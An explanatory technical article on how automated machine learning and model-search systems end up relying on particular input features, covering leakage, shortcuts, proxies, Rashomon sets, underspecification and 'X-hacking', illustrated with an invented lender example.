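# Controlling which input features automated machine learning models end up using

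## What automated model search chooses, and what it means to use a feature

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that builds a predictive model with little human involvement. A person supplies a table of past cases and names the column to predict. The software tries different learning algorithms, settings and ways of preparing the data. It gives each candidate a validation score, which measures how well it predicts cases held back from training, and returns the model, or combination of models, with the best score. The field developed because the best choices differ between data sets and depend on each other, so finding them by hand takes time and expertise. *AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of open-source AutoML packages, cites a survey in which 69% of 307 practitioners had at least partly adopted automated selection of models and settings.

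A model makes its predictions from features. A feature can be an input column (income), a quantity that software computes from columns (income divided by the average income in the postcode), or a pattern that a neural network has learned to detect (an edge in an image). People rarely pick features one by one in an AutoML run. The software includes them by default, constructs them automatically, or selects them because they raise the validation score. Developers may find out only later, if at all, which features the finished model relies on.

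### A lender's table

In this invented example, a lender wants to predict, when someone applies for a loan, whether they will default within a year. It exports a table of 10,000 past loans, 800 of which ended in default. The table has columns for income, postcode, repayment history (how many payments the applicant missed in the two years before applying), "days in collections", and the outcome. Staff fill in "days in collections" only after a borrower has defaulted, and it is zero for everyone else.

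A search's candidate pool is all the columns and derived features it may use. People decide much of this pool before any AutoML software runs. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, place AutoML mostly in the modelling stage of a project, after someone has framed the problem and gathered the data. At the lender, whoever wrote the export query did that earlier work.

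By default, the open-source package *H2O AutoML* uses every column except the outcome as a predictor. According to its documentation, users need to list predictor columns only if they want to leave some out. AutoGluon, a package that began at Amazon, discards non-numeric columns whose values do not repeat, such as user IDs, as Erickson, Mueller and colleagues describe in *AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020). "Days in collections" is numeric, so this filter keeps it. Nobody at the lender chose it as a predictor, but it stayed in the pool because nobody removed it.

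### Constructing new columns

Postcode is awkward for most algorithms, being a label with hundreds of possible values and no natural order. A common remedy is target encoding, which replaces each postcode with the default rate among past borrowers who lived there. scikit-learn's *TargetEncoder*, the implementation in a standard Python library, mixes the postcode's own rate with the overall rate, so that a handful of loans cannot produce an extreme value. With $n$ loans in the postcode, a default rate $r$ among them, an overall rate $\bar r$ and a smoothing constant $m$, the encoded value is

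$$\frac{n\,r + m\,\bar r}{n + m}.$$

With $m = 20$ and the lender's overall rate of 8%, a postcode with 40 loans and 10 defaults (a raw rate of 25%) gets the value 19.3%. A postcode with two loans and one default (a raw rate of 50%) gets 11.8%.

If a postcode has only one loan and the average includes that loan's outcome, an unsmoothed encoding copies that outcome into the inputs. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the training table into parts and computing the values for each part from the loans in the others. Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues (2026) use cross-fitting in *TabPrep*, in a set of automatic feature generators, and describe the resulting number as capturing an unadjusted association between the group and the outcome, which need not be an effect of the category itself. A high rate in one postcode may reflect low incomes, a factory closure, or anything else that differs between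 postcodes.

Other generators combine numeric columns by arithmetic or restate a number relative to a group, for instance an applicant's income minus the average income in the postcode. The number of possible features grows quickly, and fifty numeric columns already allow 2,450 ratios. Older tools generate many candidates and then discard most of them. OpenFE, for example, applies its operators across the columns and prunes the results in rounds, according to *TabDAG* (2026). TabPrep instead limits how many candidates it generates. It tries division before the other arithmetic operations, because ratios are hard for models to approximate on their own, and it draws combinations of categories at random up to a limit. The method does not guarantee that a generated feature corresponds to anything real, so the learning algorithm has to work out which ones do.

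Mainstream software now includes these generators. AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* has them built in and can apply them separately for each model, so one model in a run may receive the default rate per postcode while another does not. The lender did not ask for any of these features. The package defines the available operations, and a budget, a random draw or a score determines which columns they act on.

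### Selecting columns, algorithms and settings

Many tools then drop some of the columns. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) distinguish filters from wrappers. A filter ranks columns by a statistic that is quick to compute, such as correlation with the outcome. A wrapper trains models on different subsets of columns and keeps the subset that predicts best. Thirty columns have more than a billion subsets, so a wrapper can try only some of them. Either method would put "days in collections" at the top of the lender's table. Learning algorithms may also select columns as they train. For example, a decision tree splits on whichever column best separates the outcomes at that point, and a column it never splits on has no effect on its predictions.

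The choice of algorithm and the choice of settings depend on each other, and Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, gave the joint problem its standard form. They call it combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation:

$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_\lambda,\; \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\; \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

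Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available learning algorithms and $A^{(j)}$ is one of them, such as a random forest. $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of hyperparameter settings that this algorithm accepts, and $\lambda$ is one such setting, such as 500 trees with a maximum depth of six. The data are divided into training and validation sets in $k$ ways. In split $i$, the algorithm trains on $\mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$ and then predicts the cases in $\mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$, which it has not seen. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong those predictions are; in Auto-WEKA it is the share of misclassified cases. "Argmin" means that $A^*_{\lambda^*}$ is the combination of algorithm and setting with the lowest average loss. With $k = 5$, each candidate trains on 8,000 of the lender's loans and predicts the other 2,000 in each of the five splits, and the search compares the candidates'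 average losses.

No term in the formula refers to the meaning, origin or timing of a column. In Auto-WEKA, feature selection is an on/off switch inside $\lambda$. The learning algorithm receives the whole table unless the switch is on, in which case further settings determine the selection method. A feature therefore enters the model if the chosen configuration includes it, and that configuration is chosen on average loss alone. Auto-WEKA has 786 settings, and if each took at most ten values there would be more than $10^{47}$ combinations. It searches them by Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the loss of untried combinations. The software tests a promising one, updates the statistical model with the result, and repeats until time runs out.

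Later packages choose models differently. auto-sklearn also uses Bayesian optimisation, but it starts from pipelines that did well on similar data sets. H2O AutoML trains a preset portfolio of models and also runs random searches, giving each algorithm a share of the time that the developers fixed in advance. AutoGluon's basic design skips the search and trains a predetermined list of models. Recent versions also include tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take the whole labelled table as input and predict new rows without task-specific tuning. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes another example. These models don't need a separate step to select columns.

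Most of these packages finish by combining models into an ensemble. The simplest version is a weighted average, while stacking trains a second model on the predictions of the first ones. An ensemble depends on a column if any member with a non-zero weight does, unless the members' effects cancel exactly. Suppose the lender's model averages three members with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the third receives the default rate per postcode. If an applicant's move to another postcode shifts that member's prediction by 20 percentage points, the final prediction shifts by two. AutoGluon's second-layer models receive the original columns as well as the first layer's predictions, as Erickson and colleagues explain, so they can use a column that every first-layer model ignored.

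### Searching over network structure

When the model is a neural network, software can also search over the layers, connections and operations that make up its structure. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) describes each such method by its search space, search strategy and way of estimating performance.

The search space is the set of networks that the method can produce. Its designers fix the permitted operations and the ways of connecting them. One popular design searches only for small repeated units, or cells, and stacks copies of them in a preset order. A well-known version has two cells and requires 40 choices, each among a few building blocks or inputs. Elsken and colleagues point out that prior knowledge makes the space smaller and easier to search, but also introduces human bias and can rule out unfamiliar structures.

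The search strategy determines which network to try next. An evolutionary strategy keeps a population of networks, changes some of them slightly (for example, by adding a layer) and favours the ones that score well. A gradient-based strategy places all permitted operations $o_1, \dots, o_m$ in a layer together, instead of trying networks one at a time, and computes the mixture $y = \sum_i \alpha_i\, o_i(x)$, where the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. It adjusts the network's ordinary weights using the training data and the $\alpha_i$ using the validation data. At the end, it keeps the operation with the largest $\alpha_i$ in each layer.

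A search method can estimate each network's performance by training it fully and scoring it on validation data. This takes a lot of compute, so many methods use a faster approximation, such as extrapolating from the early part of training. A later survey with the same main title, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), adds that in "one-shot" methods the search strategy and the performance estimate cannot be separated.

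In a network that reads raw data, the features are patterns that its layers learn to detect, not items on a list. Suppose a lender adds scanned payslips to each loan application. The people who define the search space limit the kinds of pattern a network could detect, and the search picks a structure by its validation score. Training then determines whether the network responds to the printed salary or to the employer's logo.

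### Agents that write their own candidates

A modelling agent is a language-model system that writes and runs code to build a predictive model. Such an agent can work without a fixed set of options. *Structuring Open-Ended NAS* (2026) contrasts conventional architecture search, which assembles networks from predefined blocks, with methods in which a language model generates the source code and can devise new blocks. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes the space of reachable networks as essentially unbounded and proposes limiting it by having a language model draft a design with several alternatives for each slot and a conventional algorithm search among them.

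For tabular data, *stratum* (Phani, Strauss and Schelter, 2026) describes agents that profile the data, write complete pipelines, run vast numbers of them and refine the promising ones, guided by performance on held-out data. Other systems use a language model only to write features. CAAFE, an early example, keeps a language model's code edit when the validation score improves. TabFM-Auto, an extension of TabFM, has a language model write feature code for each data set around a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. In several systems of this type, the proposed feature is free-form code, which, as *TabDAG* notes, is validated by running it. This shows whether the code works, but not whether the quantity it computes makes sense for a loan decision.

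An agent can draw candidate features from any data it can read. If it has access to the lender's other tables, it can join the collections ledger to the loan table and recompute "days in collections" even after an analyst has deleted that column. The language model proposes the feature, the validation score determines whether it stays, and a person decides what data the agent can access.

### When a model uses a feature

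Being in the pool is one thing and affecting a prediction is another. Schneider and colleagues supply a definition that separates them. Write $\hat f$ for the finished model, $x$ for all the inputs that describe one case, and $x[j \to v]$ for the same case with feature $j$ set to the value $v$. The model uses feature $j$ if there is some case $x$ and some value $v$ for which

$$\hat f\big(x[j \to v]\big) \neq \hat f(x).$$

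Everything except feature $j$ stays the same, and the output changes. One such case is enough, however rare and however small the change.

The definition must be clear about what counts as an input. Suppose the learning algorithm receives the default rate per postcode, but not the postcode itself. Changing the postcode on an application and running the whole pipeline still changes the encoded rate, which can change the prediction. To find out whether a lender's model uses postcode, one has to treat the data preparation as part of $\hat f$ and vary the original column.

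The reverse confusion is also common. A model that uses income but not postcode can still make predictions that correlate with postcode, because incomes differ between postcodes. Changing only the postcode would not change any of its predictions.

### How much a feature counts

A model either uses a feature or doesn't. For example, a small model might check whether an applicant has missed a payment and whether the postcode has a high default rate, but ignore income. Feature importance measures how much a model relies on a feature, and there are several ways to compute it.

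| Applicant | Missed a payment | High-default postcode | Predicted risk | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 4% | no |
| B | yes | no | 20% | no |
| C | no | yes | 12% | no |
| D | yes | yes | 44% | yes |

The lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. It refuses only D, and so gets all four cases right.

Permutation importance is the loss in performance when the values in one column are shuffled among the applicants. If B and D swap postcodes, B's risk rises to 44%, D's falls to 20%, and two of the four decisions are now wrong. Averaged over all possible shuffles of the postcode column, accuracy drops from 100% to 75%, so the permutation importance of postcode is 25 percentage points. It is also 25 points for missed payments and zero for income.

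SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values divide a single prediction among the features. The average prediction in the table is 20% and D's is 44%, so there are 24 percentage points to explain. Revealing D's missed payment first raises the average prediction by 12 points, to 32%, and revealing the postcode then adds the other 12. In the opposite order, the postcode adds 8 points and the missed payment adds 16. Averaging over the two orders gives 14 points to the missed payment and 10 to the postcode, which add up to 24.

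A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature is set to each of its values in turn for everyone. The average prediction is 8% with "missed a payment" set to "no" for all four applicants and 32% with it set to "yes". For postcode, it rises from 12% with a low-default postcode to 28% with a high-default one. Because the plot averages over applicants, it doesn't show that a high-default postcode adds 8 points for people with a clean record and 24 for people who have missed a payment.

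Suppose the lender raises its cut-off from 30% to 50%. It now accepts everybody, and three of the four decisions are right however the postcodes are shuffled. The permutation importance of postcode falls to zero, although the predicted risk still depends on postcode as much as before. If the lender only accepts or refuses, this may not matter for these applicants. If it also sets the interest rate by predicted risk, C pays more than A because of an address. So zero importance does not show that a model ignores a feature, and anyone claiming that a model uses or ignores a feature has to say which output they mean. All three calculations also mix values from different rows, which can give misleading results when columns are correlated.

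The search can also treat feature importance and feature use as objectives. Suppose the lender wants a low error rate and few columns, and a run produces four candidates: 10% error with twelve columns, 11% with four, 12% with six, and 15% with two. The six-column model is worse than the four-column model on both objectives, so it can be dropped. The other three form the Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no other candidate does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A search that minimizes only error returns the twelve-column model, while one that minimizes both error and columns returns the front, and a person then has to decide whether using eight fewer columns is worth one more percentage point of error. Even with a single objective, many models may score within a small tolerance of the best. These models are called the Rashomon set.

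### Leaking features, shortcuts and proxies

"Days in collections" is a leaking feature, meaning that it contains information that will not exist when the lender has to make the prediction. A rule that predicts default whenever the column is above zero would be almost perfect on the validation data, because those rows are also old loans and staff have already filled in the column. For a new applicant the column is always zero, so the rule would never predict a default. Cross-fitting does not prevent this, because it keeps a loan's outcome out of its own postcode average but does not remove information recorded after the outcome from other columns. Recognising a leaking feature requires its provenance, the record of which source columns it came from and when they became available.

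The default rate per postcode can mislead a model even without a leak. For example, a large employer might close during the years the table covers, and defaults might rise in the surrounding postcodes. The encoded rate is known on the day of application, and it predicts well in the old data. If a new employer then arrives and the area recovers, the model will still rate its residents as bad risks. The feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the target in the available data but fails under the conditions of use. A random validation split cannot reveal this problem, because the validation loans come from the same years as the training loans.

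A proxy is a permitted feature that carries much of the information in a forbidden or missing one. If ethnic groups live in different parts of a city, postcode can stand in for ethnic origin, which the lender may have deliberately left out of the table. It can also stand in for household wealth, which the lender never recorded. Unlike a leak or a shortcut, a proxy may keep predicting accurately for years, and better data on defaults would give no reason to drop it. People object to the information it carries. The same postcode column can be both a proxy and a shortcut.

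## Why a validation score leaves the choice of features open

An automated search returns the candidate with the best validation score. Usually many models score about the same while relying on different columns, so the score doesn't settle which features the model uses. Validation data from the same source as the training data also can't distinguish a sound feature from one that will fail later. Among features that predict well, training tends to favour whichever is easiest to learn.

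### Many models with nearly the same score

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same death. Suppose a table has 30 columns and an analyst wants the best linear regression on five of them. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations, no two of which share more than one variable. Decision trees and neural networks behave similarly. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. When Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, on data with only three inputs, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same accuracy.

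Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \left\{ f \in \mathcal{F} \;:\; \mathbb{E}\,L(f, Z) \,\le\, \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}}, Z) + \varepsilon \right\}.$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models considered, $Z$ is a random case with its outcome, and $L$ is the loss. The reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ is often the best one found, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ can be a fixed amount or a percentage of that model's loss. Researchers have mostly studied one type of model at a time, such as decision trees. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to AutoML by letting $\mathcal{F}$ contain every model that a search could fit to a given table by varying both the algorithm and its settings.

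A small example shows how little a tight tolerance can constrain a model. Let $x_1$ be a borrower's income as verified by the lender, and let $x_2 = x_1 + e$ be the income that the borrower wrote on the form. The target, perhaps an amount repaid, is $y = x_1 + u$. In standardised units, $x_1$ and $u$ have variance 1 and $e$ has variance 0.01, and all three are independent and normal with mean zero. Consider the predictor $w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. Its error on a case is $u - (1-w)e$, so its mean squared error is

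$$1 + 0.01\,(1-w)^2.$$

With $w = 1$, the model uses only the verified income, and its mean squared error is 1. With $w = 0$, it uses only the stated income, and the error is 1.01. At a tolerance of 1%, both models and every mixture of the two belong to the Rashomon set, so a model in the set can rely on $x_1$ fully, partly or not at all.

In practice, a search can only estimate each model's error by averaging over the validation rows. On a single row, the squared errors of the two extreme models differ by $e^2 - 2ue$, which has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.2. Over 200 rows, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.014, which is larger than the mean difference of 0.01. The slightly worse model therefore gets the better score about one time in four. When a search compares hundreds of near-tied candidates, there are many more opportunities for a worse model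 to score best by chance.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between the number of near-optimal models, how much their predictions differ, and how much their input features differ. In the income example, the predictions of the two extreme models differ only by $e$, whose standard deviation is a tenth that of the predictions. Someone comparing their outputs on ordinary rows might think they were the same model, even though they share no inputs.

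### The range of reliance across good models

Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature by permutation importance in the form of a ratio: the expected loss with the feature scrambled, divided by the ordinary expected loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. For $x_1$ in the income example, it is

$$MR(w) = 1 + \frac{2w^2}{1 + 0.01\,(1-w)^2},$$

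which runs from 1 at $w = 0$ to 3 at $w = 1$.

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value of this ratio across the Rashomon set, here from 1 to 3. If the upper end is low, no good model depends much on the feature, and developers can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is high, every good model in the class depends heavily on it. A wide range means that the data don't determine how much a good model depends on the feature. The range also varies with the class of models. The predictor $2x_1 - x_2$ also has a mean squared error of 1.01, and a class that includes it has an upper end of about 8.9.

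Many analysts judge a feature's importance by deleting it and retraining the model. In the income example, deleting $x_1$ would raise the error by only about 1%, because the new model would use $x_2$ instead. But scrambling $x_1$ in the finished model with $w = 1$ triples its error. Fisher and colleagues call the change in error after retraining algorithm reliance, because it compares two models made by the same procedure. It does not measure how much either model depends on the feature.

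Real credit data show the same pattern. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several types of model, which they chose themselves without an AutoML search, on a data set from the credit-scoring company FICO. Boosted trees had a test accuracy of 72% and a two-layer additive model had 74%, a gap smaller than the variation between test folds. Scrambling the "ExternalRiskEstimate" column raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of the additive model by 1%.

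Computing the range is hard for most model classes. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists every good small tree, so that software can calculate each tree's reliance directly. Fisher and colleagues left the computation for neural networks as an open problem. Their guarantees for finite samples give intervals too wide to be practical, although the guarantees support the sample range as a sensible estimate. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) adds that a range shows which values are possible but does not estimate how important the feature is.

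### Underspecified pipelines

The choice among near-tied models matters most when conditions change. Suppose borrowers start to exaggerate their incomes and the variance of $e$ rises from 0.01 to 1. The mean squared error then rises from 1.01 to 2 for the model that uses stated income and stays at 1 for the model that uses verified income.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with similar performance on held-out data from the training source. This is a problem when those models behave differently in a new setting. The pipeline may be able to produce a model that would work there, but the validation score does not ensure that it returns that one. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) identifies this with the effect Breiman described, in which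 models fit the observed data equally well but process it in substantially different ways.

An experiment by D'Amour and colleagues tests nearly the same situation as the income example at a realistic scale. Genetic variants come in clusters of near copies, and people who build linear risk scores usually keep one variant per cluster. The researchers built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants from the clusters. The scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants. Performance varied far more on participants outside that group, and the rank correlation between the scores' performance on the two groups was only 0.135. A standard rule for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice on the British data and no better on the other data.

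Even the random seed can change what a network relies on. The same team trained 100 systems to work out whom a pronoun refers to, all built on the language model BERT and differing only in their seeds. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. Each system's associations between gender and occupation correlated with US employment statistics, but the strength of this correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relationship with accuracy. Ranking the systems by accuracy would have been a poor way to find one that relied less on gender.

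### Validation data from the same source

A random split gives the training and validation rows the same regularities, including accidental ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the consequence with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify the images by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller. All three rules work on test images that follow the same pattern. The researchers' network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the objects.

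*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states formally that training minimises an estimate of risk on one distribution, which by definition leaves performance on any other distribution open. More rows from the same source only make that estimate more precise. Geirhos and colleagues note that large data sets still contain many shortcuts.

In the star example, the shortcut and the intended rule score equally well, but a leaking feature often scores higher than the intended rule. In the lender's table, "days in collections" predicts past defaults better than anything known on the day of application, and a larger validation set would only make the search more certain to choose it. D'Amour and colleagues treat such cases as a structural conflict between the score and the intended use, distinct from underspecification. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which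 doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. Repeated training runs should all show the same defect when the wrong feature scores higher, but they may differ when the options score equally, as the pronoun systems did.

Better data collection can remove some shortcuts but not others, depending on where they come from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes misleading correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from sampling. Water birds appear on water more often than land birds do, so even a perfect sample of photographs would let a model classify birds by their background. If a photographer's signature appears only on the photographs of water birds, a better sample would remove that correlation.

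No statistical test on the data table can determine which correlations a model ought to use. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious and found that few relied on a formal causal definition. Instead, researchers asked whether the feature was relevant to the task, whether it would hold on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether using it would cause harm. These criteria can conflict with a causal definition and with each other. For example, the height of the tide does not cause moonlight, but it can help predict it because the phase of the moon affects both. A lender's postcode column might remain predictive on new data and still be objectionable because using it causes harm.

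### Features that are easy to learn

When several features would score about equally well, something else determines which one the model uses. In the income example, it could be a routine penalty on large weights. Add 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error, and the best $w$ drops from 1 to about 0.52. Now record the stated income in units ten times smaller, so that its numbers are ten times larger and it needs only a tenth of the weight. The best $w$ falls to about 0.1, and the model relies mostly on the stated income, although its mean squared error has changed by less than 1%. (Software that standardises the columns first avoids this particular effect.)

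Neural networks have a similar tendency without any explicit penalty. Researchers call it simplicity bias: training by gradient descent learns simpler patterns first. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse it for a wide network with two layers. Each training example is the sum of a core feature $v_c$ that always goes with its class $c$, a spurious feature $v_s$ that usually does, and noise. In the first steps of training, the contributions of the two features to the output grow in proportion to

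$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $n_c$ is the number in class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature in class $c$ and in the other class, $c'$. Suppose the two classes are equally large, and the spurious feature appears in 95% of one and 5% of the other. The fractions are then 0.5 for the core feature and 0.45 for the spurious one. If the spurious feature's signal is twice as strong, squaring makes its factor four times as large. Its contribution then grows 3.6 times as fast as the core feature's, even though the core feature predicts the class more reliably.

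A second theorem covers a slightly later stage of training. Let $R_s$ and $R_c$ be the noise in the spurious and core features, each divided by the strength of that feature's signal. If very few examples break the spurious pattern, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output for typical examples, plus terms that shrink as the data grow. When $R_s$ is a twentieth of $R_c$, the bound is about 0.07, where the labels are $+1$ and $-1$. By then the network has fitted most examples with the spurious feature, so it has little error left from which to learn the core one.

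The theorems describe early training in a simplified network and do not cover the decision trees that many AutoML runs select. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also notes that models sometimes adopt a shortcut that is no easier to learn than the intended feature. Still, how easily a model learns a feature depends partly on choices made during the search. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons. Other such choices include activation functions, which some methods learn from data, and whether to add ready-made ratios to tabular data.

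### When the score does settle the matter

Small changes to the income example show how widely the argument applies. The second column of the table gives the values of $w$ for which the error is within 1% of the best. The third shows how often the model using only stated income beats the one using only verified income on the validation rows.

| Version of the example | Weights $w$ within tolerance | Stated income wins |
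|---|---|---|
| Original, 200 validation rows | 0 to 1 | about 24% of the time |
| 10,000 validation rows | 0 to 1 | almost never |
| Stated income much less accurate (variance of $e$ is 1) | 0.9 to 1 | almost never |
| Target almost free of noise (variance of $u$ is 0.01) | 0.9 to 1 | almost never |
| Stated income an exact copy of verified income | 0 to 1 | always a tie |

When the features have little redundancy, every good model has to use $x_1$. With many rows, the search reliably finds the best model, although someone willing to accept a 1% loss could still choose any of the others. Having many rows does not help if the two columns are identical in the available data and differ only in later data.

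Noise widens the choice of models when the tolerance is a percentage of the best achievable error, and narrows it when the limit is absolute. *VAR* (2025) reports theoretical results that noise enlarges Rashomon sets, and the table shows the same. *Data as a Lever* (2025) argues that the set shrinks when the classes in a data set overlap more, provided the standard for a good model stays fixed. For example, if the lender accepts any model with a mean squared error of up to 1.01, raising the variance of $u$ from 1 to 1.005 narrows the acceptable weights from 0–1 to about 0.3–1.

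Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, suggests that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems such as image recognition, where the input determines the label. That holds if only one feature determines the label. The star and moon pictures have no noise, yet shape and location each give the right answer every time.

Validation data collected under the conditions where the model is used would catch many shortcuts and leaks. If borrowers there exaggerate their incomes as much as in the changed conditions above, 200 rows of their data would almost always favour the verified income. But the lender has to wait a year to learn whether new borrowers default, and by then conditions may have changed again. Such data also would not rule out proxies.

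### Multiplicity as an opportunity

If many models score almost equally, developers may be able to insist on acceptable features with little loss of accuracy. Rudin and colleagues argue this for noisy tabular problems such as lending, healthcare and bail. Noise makes complex models overfit, so analysts move to simpler classes, in which a larger share of the models comes close to the best score. When the set of near-best models (the Rashomon set) is large, it is also likely to contain simple models, because simple functions can approximate many of the complex ones in it. On the FICO data, a decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy, similar to boosted trees and a neural network. People can see which columns such a tree uses. If they have a list of all the good trees, they can also discard those that break a rule, without running a new search for each rule.

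The pronoun experiment supports this view, since the systems that relied less on gender were not noticeably less accurate. But nothing in an ordinary search favors the acceptable models, so someone has to define what is acceptable and search for it. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites work showing that similarly accurate models can discriminate to very different degrees, so one picked by chance may discriminate far more than the best available.

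Avoiding a column also does not always avoid the information it carries. If the lender objects to stated income because applicants can exaggerate it, switching to verified income solves the problem and even reduces the error slightly. But the predictions barely change, so the switch does almost nothing for a lender that objects to using income at all. A model without income might be much less accurate, and the size of that loss cannot be estimated from the near-tie between the two columns.

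Leaking features are a harder case. With "days in collections" in the table, the best model has an error rate close to zero. Only 8% of the loans defaulted, so predicting that nobody will default gives an error rate of 8%, and a model that doesn't use the leaking column may do only a little better. No such model comes within one percentage point of the best one, so the Rashomon set contains only models that use the leak. The lender has to delete the column, and anything computed from it, before it can choose between sound models.

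## Experiments comparing equally accurate AutoML models

Several groups have run AutoML software on public data sets and compared the features that models with similar scores rely on. All of them used tabular data and scored the models on held-out rows from the same source as the training rows. The results show how much the features used can vary between these models, but no group tested how the models behave after deployment.

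### Searching for a convenient explanation

An analyst who wants to claim that a prediction barely depends on some feature can train many models, keep the accurate ones and report the one whose feature importances suit the claim, all without falsifying anything. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish only the statistically significant ones.

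They tested how easy it would be on 23 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes from OpenML, a public repository. For each data set, they first trained a random forest with default settings as a baseline and found the feature it relied on most, measured by the average size of the feature's SHAP values. They then ran auto-sklearn for an hour, searching for accuracy alone. Among the models that were more accurate than the baseline, they counted those in which that feature was not among the three most important.

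In about a third of the data sets, the top feature stayed in the top three in every more accurate model. In a similar share, it fell out of the top three in almost all of them. An analyst could not have hidden the top feature in the first group with an hour of ordinary searching, while in the second group it would have been hard to find a more accurate model that still ranked it highly.

These models were not exactly equal in accuracy, since each only had to beat the baseline, whether by a little or a lot. On small data sets, the difference could also be luck. The researchers held out a fifth of the 1,000 rows in the German Credit data, so a model could beat the baseline by classifying just one more of 200 applicants correctly. A feature leaving the top three also means different things in different data sets, since the smallest had four features and the largest had 1,776.

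The SHAP values also add some noise. They are slow to compute, so Sharma and colleagues used only 100 test rows per data set and took the replacement values from another 50 rows. If a feature's SHAP values follow a normal distribution around zero, their average size over 100 rows has a standard error of about 8%. Two features of similar importance could easily swap places in a different sample. A fall from first place to tenth is less likely to be due to chance.

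A feature can also keep its rank while its effect changes direction. In a heart-disease data set, height was among the baseline's most important features. Sharma and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's SHAP values for height. The line fell for several models that beat the baseline, meaning greater height lowered the predicted risk, but it rose or stayed flat for other models, including the baseline. An analyst could publish a plot from one of the models with a falling line and leave out the others.

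### Adding the explanation to the search

In that experiment, auto-sklearn ignored SHAP values while it searched. A more determined analyst could include them in the objective. The income example from the previous section, with a weight of $w$ on verified income and $1-w$ on stated income, shows what happens then. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the mean, so the average size for verified income is about $0.8w$. An analyst who wants verified income to look unimportant has two quantities to minimise:

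$$1 + 0.01\,(1-w)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8\,w.$$

Raising $w$ reduces the model's error and increases its reliance on verified income, so every value of $w$ from 0 to 1 lies on the Pareto front. The analyst can pick $w = 0$, which removes verified income from the model and raises the error by 1%.

Sharma and colleagues built a tool that does this kind of search over auto-sklearn's algorithms and settings. They ran it for 12 hours on the baseline's four most important features in each data set, 92 features in total, once with Bayesian optimisation and once with random sampling. Bayesian optimisation did better on most features. On these, it took an average of three hours less to reach the lowest SHAP value that random sampling found. On the others, random sampling was ahead by about 55 minutes.

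The researchers summarise this as a threefold speed-up. Three hours is about three times 55 minutes, but both figures are leads, not total running times, and a three-hour lead could mean finishing in nine hours instead of twelve. The evidence that directing the search usually helps is clearer than the evidence for the factor of three.

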